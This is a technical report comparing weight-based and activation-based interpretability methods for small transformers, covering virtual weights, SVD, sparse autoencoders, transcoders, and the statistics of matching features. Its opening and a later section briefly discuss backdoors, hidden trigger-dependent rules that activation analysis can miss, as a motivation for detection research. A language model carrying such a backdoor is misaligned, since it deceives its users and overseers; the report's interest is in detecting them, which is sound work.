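# Reading weights versus reading activations: what each finds in very small transformers

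## Two ways to look inside a small transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters). When used as a language model, it gives a probability for each token that might come next. Training sets the model's weights, which are matrices of numbers that then stay the same for every input. Running the trained model on a text produces a second set of numbers, the activations, which change with the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, can start from either set. They can multiply and factor the weight matrices without running the model, or they can run it on a lot of text, record the activations and search them for patterns.

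Most work reads activations. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that this has a drawback, because it requires a forward pass (a run of the model on a specific input) before there is anything to interpret. That matters for a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output only when a trigger appears in the text. An investigator who never tries the trigger won't record the activations that would reveal the rule. The weights contain the rule regardless of the input, though it is far from obvious that anyone could recognise it there.

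Small transformers are well suited to comparing reading weights with reading activations, because a researcher can write out their matrix products in full and also collect billions of activations. "Small" here means one to a few layers and between about two thousand and a few tens of millions of parameters (individual trained numbers).

### One token's path through one layer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer without the normalization steps and bias terms that complicate most models, so it suits a first walk-through. It has about 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Suppose the text so far ends in "ACETYLCHOLIN", where the last token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E".

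The embedding matrix, W_E, holds a vector of 256 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model first looks up the vector for "IN" and adds a fixed vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream holds one vector for each token in the text, and every later part of the model reads from and adds to these vectors.

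The next step is attention, the only one that moves information between positions. This model has four attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. It takes the dot product of the query at "IN" with the key at every position up to and including "IN", divides each by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights. A fourth matrix, W_O, expands the average back to 256 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at "IN".

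The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. One matrix maps the 256 numbers to 1,024, one for each neuron; the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero; another matrix maps the rest back to 256, and the MLP adds this to the stream too. Last, the unembedding matrix, W_U, has a row of 256 numbers for every token. The dot product of a token's row with the final stream is that token's logit, its raw score, and a softmax over all 4,096 logits gives the probabilities. With x₀ for the stream after embedding, the whole model is three lines:

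x₁ = x₀ + the sum of the four heads' outputs

x₂ = x₁ + W_out ReLU(W_in x₁)

logits = W_U x₂

Since each step only adds, the logit of "E" splits exactly into three parts, which come directly from the embedding, from attention and from the MLP. Weight-reading depends heavily on this split.

### Products of matrices: QK, OV and virtual weights

A single entry in one of these matrices means nothing by itself, because multiplying W_V by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and W_O by its inverse changes the entries but not the model's outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the same observation about the residual stream, which can be rotated without affecting behaviour if all the matrices that read from or write to it are rotated too. Products of matrices are unaffected by such changes, at least when they run all the way from one meaningful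 unit to another.

In each head, the QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, alone determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, alone determines what the head adds to the stream once it attends. Multiplying the QK product by the embedding on both sides gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens. Multiplying the OV product by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table of how attending to any token affects the logit of any other. Each table has about 17 million entries for a vocabulary of 4,096 and, as Elhage and colleagues note, 2.5 billion for a more usual vocabulary of 50,000.

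These products are examples of virtual weights, a concept the same paper introduced. A virtual weight is the direct connection between two units, found by multiplying the matrices between them. The simplest runs from an input token to an output logit through the residual stream alone, and its matrix is W_U W_E. In a model with no layers, this product would be the entire model, and it could at best approximate how often each token follows each other token.

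A made-up example with a stream of two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the embedding of "New" be (2, 1) and the unembedding row of "York" be (1.5, 0.5). The virtual weight from "New" to "York" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the presence of "New" raises the logit of "York" by 3.5. Two more pairs of tokens fill out the table:

| Input token and its embedding | "York" (1.5, 0.5) | "Diego" (−0.5, 1.5) | "Kong" (1, 1) |
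|---|---|---|---|
| "New" (2, 1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| "San" (−1, 2) | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| "Hong" (1, 1.5) | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

The right continuation has the highest score in every row, so the model works. But the weight from "New" to "Kong" is 3, larger than the 2.5 from "Hong" to "Kong", even though "New Kong" is not a phrase people write. This happens because the three pairs share two dimensions, and nine weights built from two-dimensional vectors cannot all take their best values. A weight that is a by-product of this shared space, and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, is called an interference weight. Turner and colleagues found large, useless interference weights in their trained model.

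Virtual weights describe the link between any two units connected through the residual stream, such as a token and a neuron, a neuron and a logit, or a head in one layer and a head in the next. They cannot be extended through the ReLU, because whether a neuron is on depends on the sum of all its inputs, and no fixed product of matrices can represent that. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their 2021 analysis and called the omission a major weakness.

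### Features and superposition

Neurons are poor units for reading an MLP, though they are the obvious choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper calls a one-layer transformer with an MLP "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

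Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. When the property is present, the activation vector contains some multiple of a fixed vector, and when several properties are present, their vectors add up. Features are easy to find when each has its own dimension, but they often share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed why by training very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. The networks used a matrix W to compress, its transpose to expand, and a bias and a ReLU at the end. When every feature was active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were mostly absent, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.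 Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

To see how it can work, take five vectors of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature with value 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, which a bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, their false readings on it add to 0.62. The bias removes only half of this, so the feature appears to be present when it is not. This seldom happens if features are rare, so the network can represent three extra features with only occasional errors. How much overlap is useful therefore depends on how often features occur together in the training data.

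### Searching the activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling overlapping features apart. It is a separate network, with one hidden layer much wider than the activation vector it receives. Bricken and colleagues write the vector x as a bias plus a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)ᵢ

Training minimises the squared error between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ (the L1 penalty). The error term pushes the dictionary of directions to account for the activations, while the penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any given token, on the assumption that the model's own features are also rarely active. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model, which has 512 neurons.

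A few choices in this procedure affect any comparison with the weights. The researcher sets the number of features, and Bricken and colleagues made dictionaries with as few as 512 entries and as many as 131,072 from the same 512 neurons. The objective ignores what a direction does to the model's output. This let them use downstream effects as an independent check, but it also means that an SAE can assign a direction to something the model never uses. They were wary of stronger algorithms because these might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot extract. They took no position on whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

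An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but shows little about how an MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder addresses this. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines it as a network with the same wide, sparse hidden layer as an SAE, but trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and the sparsity penalty stays. The trained transcoder can then replace the MLP, though this introduces some error.

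Transcoders make weights considerably easier to read. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one, at the same token, is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the input, so the dot product acts as a virtual weight between features instead of neurons. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows which tokens directly activate it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens included "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European and mostly Polish surnames. GPT-2 small has about 120 million parameters, well above the sizes this report covers.

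To use a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether the current token is inside quotation marks, labels many tokens for it, and fits a simple classifier or regression to the activations. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation vector. If it predicts the label well on new text, the activations carry the property in a form that a single direction can pick out. This does not show that the model uses that direction, and a probe cannot find a property that nobody thought to label.

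### What the investigator is allowed to use

"Reading the weights" covers several different situations. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of other networks and asked what those networks did, under rules that varied between experiments. For three character-level transformers, Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding, so that nothing connected the remaining arrays to characters, and forbade running the models, even on made-up vectors. For pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, which are much larger, Claude also had the embedding matrix and the vocabulary. In a later phase, it could write its own prompts and see the attention patterns they produced, but never the model's text or logits.

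The comparison depends on the levels of access listed in the table. Data-free means using no text or other inputs from the model's training distribution. Run-free is stricter and excludes all forward passes, even on invented inputs.

| Access | What it allows | Example | Data-free | Run-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight arrays only | QK and OV products, their spectra, connections between heads | Kundu, character-level models | Yes | Yes |
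| Weights, tokenizer and embeddings | Tables from token to token; virtual weights to named logits | Elhage and colleagues (2021), one-layer models | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and forward passes on invented inputs | Attention patterns and outputs on random or self-written text | Elhage and colleagues (2021), repeated random tokens | Yes | No |
| Weights and a dictionary trained earlier on activations | Virtual weights between features | Dunefsky and colleagues, surname feature | Only when reading | Only when reading |
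| Weights and training-like text | New SAEs, transcoders and probes; effects of single weights on the loss | Bricken and colleagues; Turner and colleagues | No | No |

An analysis can be data-free, using no real text, and still require running the model. Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed its earlier occurrence, by running a two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. They examined attention patterns, which are activations, so it would be a mistake to credit the result to the weights alone. A run includes the softmax and everything else that a product of matrices leaves out. A QK table gives a score for each pair of tokens, but how much attention a token receives also depends on the scores of the other tokens in the sequence that can be attended to.

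In practice, both boundaries can be unclear. To find out which heads in the character-level models were induction heads, Kundu ran the full models on random characters repeated twice. With all characters equally likely, no head in the English model or the romanised Japanese one passed the threshold, so Kundu drew the characters at their training-text frequencies instead. The inputs were still nonsense, but they now reflected a statistic of the data. The boundary between reading weights and running the model was unclear in the Gemma test, where Claude in some runs multiplied normalised embedding rows by W_V and W_O. This is a product of weights, but it is also part of a forward pass. Kundu allowed it because the path involved no attention pattern and no MLP, which seems a reasonable place to draw the line.

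A ready-made dictionary is the hardest case to classify. Anyone with a trained transcoder can compute its virtual weights without running any text, but its directions were learned from activations, using about 1.64 billion samples for the one that Turner and colleagues fitted to their one-layer model. Corrections can bring in still more data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that one method for suppressing interference reweights connections by how often features are active together, so its results depend on the dataset used for the counts. An overlap between such a dictionary and an SAE is weaker evidence for weight-reading than it seems, since both were fitted using activations. The cleaner test is whether the weight matrices alone yield the same features that dictionaries and probes find when the same model runs on text.

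## How to tell whether two methods found the same feature

Suppose a researcher uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a weight matrix into orthogonal input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix stretches them, and picks one direction, w. An SAE trained on activations in the same space gives a dictionary of directions d₁ to dₘ. To claim that one of these is the same feature as w, the researcher needs a measure of agreement and a threshold that chance matches rarely reach. The dictionary must also be a reliable reference, which is doubtful because two SAEs trained on the same data can give quite different dictionaries.

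### Ways to measure agreement

Most studies compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The simplest test computes it between w and every dᵢ and keeps the largest value, so several directions can match the same dᵢ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoid this with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature a different partner while maximizing the average similarity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the two procedures and found that the sets of matched features were almost identical.

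Like a transcoder feature, an SAE feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so the researcher also has to choose which one to compare. A real match can look poor if they choose the wrong one. The encoder vector is the natural choice to compare with a direction that a weight matrix reads from the residual stream, and the decoder vector with a direction that a matrix writes to it.

Cosines are misleading when two methods find the same few dimensions but divide them up differently. For example, a direction w that mixes three perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each, although it lies entirely within their span. A subspace overlap test detects this by projecting w onto the span of a group of dictionary directions and measuring how much of its squared length remains, which in this example is all of it. The test doesn't identify which directions inside the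 span are the features. High scores are also easy to get in a narrow model, since a span of k dimensions captures on average k/p of the squared length of a random direction in p dimensions. Four dimensions capture 25% if p is 16 and 1.6% if p is 256.

Another option is to run the model on text and correlate the two readings token by token. If both readings are linear, their correlation is

wᵀΣd / √(wᵀΣw · dᵀΣd)

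where d is the vector the second feature reads with and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. Two directions that look different can therefore correlate closely if they differ only where the activations hardly vary. They can also correlate because two separate properties tend to occur together, such as a closing quotation mark and the word "said" shortly after it, and the agreement would then break down on other text. Rare features need a lot of text. The least reproducible features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, or 18 times in 10,000 tokens.

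Finally, the researcher can remove each direction and compare the effects. To remove a direction w, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation vector x with x − (x·w)w, runs the rest of the model, and records how its predictions change. This tests what the model does with the direction. But removing either of two different directions may have much the same effect if later layers use only the part they have in common. Average loss is an especially weak basis for comparison, because many unrelated removals can raise it by the same amount, while changes in individual logits are more specific.

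### How good a match luck produces

The best of many cosines is never zero, even for random directions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle θ between two random unit vectors in p dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(p−2). Substituting t = cos θ gives the density of the cosine:

g(t) = C (1 − t²)^((p−3)/2), with C = Γ(p/2) / (√π Γ((p−1)/2))

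Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For p = 16 the exponent is 6.5 and C is about 1.52. Integrating g from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.0054, and including cosines below −0.6 doubles this to 0.0109. A dictionary four times the model's width has 64 directions, and the chance that none of them comes that close to w is (1 − 0.0109)⁶⁴ = 0.496. So for any w at all, the best of 64 random directions has a cosine above 0.6 about half the time. The same calculation for other widths gives:

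| Width of the model | Directions in the dictionary | Typical (median) best cosine by luck | Best cosine that luck exceeds 1% of the time | Chance that luck exceeds 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 11% |
| 64 | 256 | 0.37 | 0.49 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 256 | 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.27 | practically zero |

The table uses the absolute value of the cosine, which suits singular vectors because their sign is arbitrary. If the sign matters, the medians fall to 0.55, 0.34 and 0.20, and the chance of exceeding 0.7 in 16 dimensions falls to 5.5%.

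Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, count two features as matching if their cosine is at least 0.7. That is a strict test in GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, but in a 16-dimensional model about one arbitrary direction in nine would pass it. The number of dimensions affects chance matches much more than the size of the dictionary does. The largest dictionary Bricken and colleagues made for their one-layer model has 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, yet the typical best match by chance has a cosine of only about 0.2.

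These figures are probably too low for real models, whose activations vary far more along some directions than others. Directions from either method are likely to concentrate in the same part of the space, which makes chance matches closer. A fairer baseline would draw random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated random dictionaries this way.

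### How much an SAE depends on its random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30% of their features. Some of the unmatched features had clear explanations, so a single SAE probably misses features that another run would have found.

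All of these models are much larger than the small transformers compared here. There is some reason to expect more overlap in the small transformers, since overlap was higher with smaller models and smaller dictionaries. It was also higher for SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the type described earlier, than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations for each token.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this feature by feature, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. In the older ReLU SAEs, up to 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training didn't eliminate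 unstable features in TopK SAEs, and their share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

The paper's main finding is that the unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. Removing four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones activate, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable features of one SAE also spanned roughly the same space as those of another. Some of this overlap is expected by chance because the space is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available, and a random space of 450 dimensions would already capture 59% of any direction. Better evidence for a shared space is that directions taken from one SAE described another SAE's unstable features nearly as well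 as those of the SAE they came from.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen in a synthetic test that placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space. The SAEs recovered the plane much better than chance, but individual SAE features for it reappeared in only about 25% of other runs. Many different pairs of axes describe a plane equally well, and different runs found different pairs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

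Many unstable SAE features respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable features more often respond to phrases like "so as to". Multiplying weights by the embedding matrix is a good way to find properties of single tokens, so the SAE may be least reliable as a reference for the features that weight-reading should find best.

### What more data changes

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2.2% to 16.9% to 28.9%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference by 25 million tokens, so low reconstruction error does not mean that the features have settled. Even two fully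 trained SAEs can differ considerably, so 100% is not the right ceiling for these percentages.

They may even overstate the overlap. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a shared seed had helped produce the matches in an earlier study.

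A weaker criterion would have counted many more features as the same. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 66.6% of the TopK features, regardless of how similar the partners were. Agreement alone isn't enough, because matched features can have different meanings. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature's description was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. Chance would almost never produce such a cosine in a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B, so even a match far above chance doesn't guarantee that two features mean the same thing.

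Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under certain conditions. One is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, which more data can't ensure. Another is that both runs minimise the same objective. An SVD of the weights and an SAE minimise different objectives, so the theorem is no reason to expect them to agree.

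### Interpretable features in untrained models

Researchers often defend an SAE by showing that its features are interpretable. In automated tests, a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are.

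Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high automated interpretability score requires a trained model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights of the same mean and variance as the originals, then scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

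A possible explanation for the result of that control is that a random model still represents the same token consistently. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the properties present in the text, multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change but z stays the same, so an SAE can recover properties of the text from a model that has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues' result is about the scores. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models. In later layers of the trained models, they found that features clearly responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few. The problem also seems less serious in small models. The gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues' scores did separate a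 trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Reproducibility also works as a check in GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random copy, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the descriptions could still score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues left the model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged and restricted the SAE, requiring each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also matched normal SAEs on a causal test, in which an edit must change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, and their experiments with planted features support this conclusion.

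However, this restriction still left plenty of room to learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas the cosine expected by chance in a model of this width is about 0.09. When the directions were fixed, the score on the causal test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. Similar effects are therefore some evidence of a shared feature, but that evidence is limited because a random dictionary scores fairly close to a trained one.

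### When the weights and the activations disagree

If one SAE lacks a direction found in the weights, little follows, because an SAE trained with another seed might have it. The researcher should look for the direction in several SAEs and in the spans of their unstable features. If it is missing from all of them, the activations probably hardly vary along it on the SAEs' training text. The direction might then be useless, like an interference weight, or it might respond to something the text doesn't contain, like a backdoor trigger, and more text of the same kind won't show which.

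An SAE feature with no counterpart in the weights is good evidence that the weight analysis missed something if the feature reappears across seeds and is absent from SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights. A feature that doesn't reappear across seeds could be an accident of initialisation, and one that also appears in the random copy could be a property of the text that any network would preserve. The information may still be in the weights, since the researcher may have multiplied the wrong matrices or compared the wrong vector. But the feature may also depend on which inputs occur together and how often, and a weight matrix doesn't include those frequencies.

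## What the weights fix and what only the data decides

The weights determine a model's output for every possible sequence of tokens, but they don't show which sequences occur in real text. Activations carry a lot of structure from the data that the model never uses, and the activations at a single layer aren't enough to tell it apart from the structure the model does use.

### Stretching and variance

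Take a layer with two inputs and the weight matrix W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first input and passes on the second unchanged. Its singular values are 2 and 1, so its top singular direction is the first axis. Suppose that on real text the first input has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 16, and the two are uncorrelated. The input covariance is then Σ = diag(1, 16), and the output covariance is

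WΣWᵀ = diag(2² × 1, 1² × 16) = diag(4, 16)

Applying SVD to W ranks the first axis at the top, while running the model and applying PCA (principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the activations vary along them) ranks the second axis at the top. Both rankings are right, because SVD measures how much the output would change for a given change in the input, while PCA measures how much the output does change on this text. The two would agree if the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance, because WΣWᵀ would then be a multiple of WWᵀ.

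In this example, the methods find the same axes and differ only in how they order them. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the axes differ too. The off-diagonal entries of Σ become 2, those of the output covariance become 4, and the direction of greatest variance turns about 17 degrees away from the second axis. W does not change, so it is not enough to determine this rotation.

The example treats W and Σ as unrelated, which is too pessimistic for a trained model. Training fits the weights to the data, so W may contain some information about Σ.

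### The rank limit of SVD

Even with uniform inputs, SVD has trouble with superposition because it returns at most as many directions as the rank of the matrix. An attention head with 64-dimensional value vectors has an OV product of rank at most 64, however wide the residual stream is, so SVD gives at most 64 input directions for that head. For any matrix that reads from a 256-dimensional stream, the maximum is 256, but the model may store thousands of features in that stream.

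If the columns of a 2 × 5 matrix W are the five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, then WWᵀ is 2.5 times the identity matrix, and both singular values are √2.5, or about 1.58. SVD gives only two directions in the plane for the five features, and it doesn't determine which two, because any perpendicular pair is equally valid.

Exact ties like this are rare in trained matrices, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. The singular vectors of diag(1.01, 1) lie along the axes. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries, a change of about 1%, rotates them by 32 degrees. When singular values are close together, only the span of their vectors is meaningful, much as with the unstable SAE features in GPT-2. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular, so they can't all match features in superposition, which overlap. Their sign is arbitrary too, but a feature that passes through a ReLU may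 exist on only one side of zero, while the opposite direction stands for something unrelated.

SVD can still be useful. A single head may read only a few dozen features, in which case its rank isn't a constraint. If the model stores related features in similar directions, a singular vector may be a reasonable average of them. Early experiments on OV matrices found singular vectors that corresponded to lists of related tokens, and removing one of these directions mainly affected the predictions of tokens on its list. But the experiments couldn't rule out that the model computes with mixtures of several singular vectors.

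Readable token lists are also fairly weak evidence. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching text, applies SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Its leading directions also tend to be interpretable, even though no neural network is involved. The same caution applies to the SAE features that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers.

*Beyond Components* (2025) develops the method further by splitting attention heads and MLPs into singular directions, to separate functions that overlap within one component. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes decomposing MLP weights as a training-free alternative to SAEs. Each matrix still has at most as many singular vectors as the residual stream has dimensions, although the many matrices that read from the stream can together have more.

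Sparsity lets an SAE list more features than dimensions, but it is a property of the inputs, so a researcher can't get it from the weight matrix alone. A researcher can run a sparse method on the rows of a matrix, for example by treating 4,096 token embeddings as 4,096 samples, but this assumes that each row combines a few features.

### Attention scores compete

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLP as a combination of bigram and skip-trigram tables, readable from the weights without running the model. The bigram table gives the effect of the current token on each possible next token. A skip-trigram adds one earlier token, as in "keep … in → mind". The QK product gives the score for attending from "in" to "keep", and the OV product gives how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind".

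The bigram part is correct. The softmax causes trouble for the skip-trigrams, because more attention to one token means less for all the others. Suppose a language contains only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three characters and must predict the fourth. Either of the first two characters alone leaves T and F equally likely.

No sum of separate contributions can solve this. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts that A, B, C and D add to the logit of T minus the logit of F, with any constant contribution from Q included in a and b. The strings require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + c + d > 0. They also require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so a + b + c + d < 0, which contradicts the first result.

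A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve it, using these scores for attention from Q:

| Token attended to | Head 1: score | Head 1: logit raised | Head 2: score | Head 2: logit raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | none | 100,000 | none |
| B | 100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |

On "BCQ", head 1 gives nearly all its attention to B and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to C and raises F, the correct answer. On "ACQ", head 2 attends to A and adds nothing, while head 1 attends to C and raises T.

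Someone reading the tables entry by entry would get this model wrong. One head has the skip-trigram "C … Q → T" and the other has "C … Q → F", with equal scores, so they appear to cancel and C appears to make no difference. B also seems irrelevant in head 1 because attending to it raises no logit, but its large score switches the head off. Similarly, a head in a real language model that suggests related nouns in news articles could have no effect in code because it attends strongly to Python keywords and adds nothing when it does. It is unclear how often trained models do this. In one informal attempt, bigrams and skip-trigrams described trained one-layer models only moderately well.

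One of the framework paper's authors accepted the example, called it competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to proteins competing for the same binding site. A table of binding strengths is still correct when one protein blocks another, but you have to account for the blocking when you use it. This is a fair defence of the weights, because applying the softmax to the QK scores for a whole sequence gives the right answer for all four strings. But the stronger claim, that each entry can be understood by itself, is wrong.

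The author also saw an advantage in an account that doesn't depend on a particular set of texts. A list of which tokens block which others in practice may be wrong for unusual text, which safety researchers care a great deal about. The author had once studied arithmetic in language models by running them only on arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared, but on the full training distribution the same components did other things, often as their main function.

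Still, the weights don't show which sequences to check. A computer can easily list every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, but there are 69 billion sequences of three tokens, and real contexts are much longer. The author also granted that only the training text, or some other outside standard, separates useful skip-trigrams from ones that look like bugs. The same is true of interference weights.

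### Activations contain structure that the model doesn't use

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue against relying on activations. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the activations' distribution, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. They worry that SAEs, PCA and similar methods find features of the activations when applied to one layer at a time.

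In the first example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and every point in the data lies on a complicated curve. The model treats x and y as unrelated, but the curve still appears in its activations, so a method that looks for structure there will find it. Text has a vast number of statistical regularities, and a small model can't learn to use all of them. Fully explaining its activations could therefore be harder than explaining what it does.

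In another example, the direction that matters can be read directly from the weights. An MLP with ten ReLU neurons takes a number x and approximates x². Its output matrix, W_out, combines the ten activations along one direction and ignores the other nine dimensions. An SAE or PCA trained on the ten activations will return several directions, probably none of them W_out. Chughtai and Bushnaq then make the example more realistic, with 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 functions. Each function needs ten neurons, so the sets of neurons have to overlap. The weights still determine which directions matter, but nobody can find those directions by inspecting the weights.

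An SAE can also divide up the right information in the wrong way. Suppose the activations represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries will learn the four combinations, because then only one entry is active at a time, whereas separate entries for colour and shape would need two active at once. The weights of the later layers could show which division is right, because a weight vector that reads only colour has the same dot product with the activation for a blue square as with the activation for a blue circle.

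An SAE can also learn separate entries for features instead of entries for their combinations. If two groups of features each have k active at once, describing every active pair takes k² active entries, while describing the groups separately takes 2k. With three active in each group, that is 9 against 6, so the SAE would tend to learn separate entries. Chughtai and Bushnaq say in the discussion of their post that the model doesn't necessarily use the sparser description.

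Readers of the post suggested testing each feature by changing it and running the rest of the model. That would expose the unused curve, since changing a property the model ignores shouldn't affect the output. It is less helpful for finding the exact feature, because changing a direction that merely resembles the real one will also have an effect. Another reader argued that it hardly matters whether the model uses "red square" or "red" and "square", as long as people can understand the SAE's version. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same argument would justify using the original neurons, which describe the activations without error. This reply is only partly convincing, because the point of an SAE is that its features are easier for people to understand than neurons.

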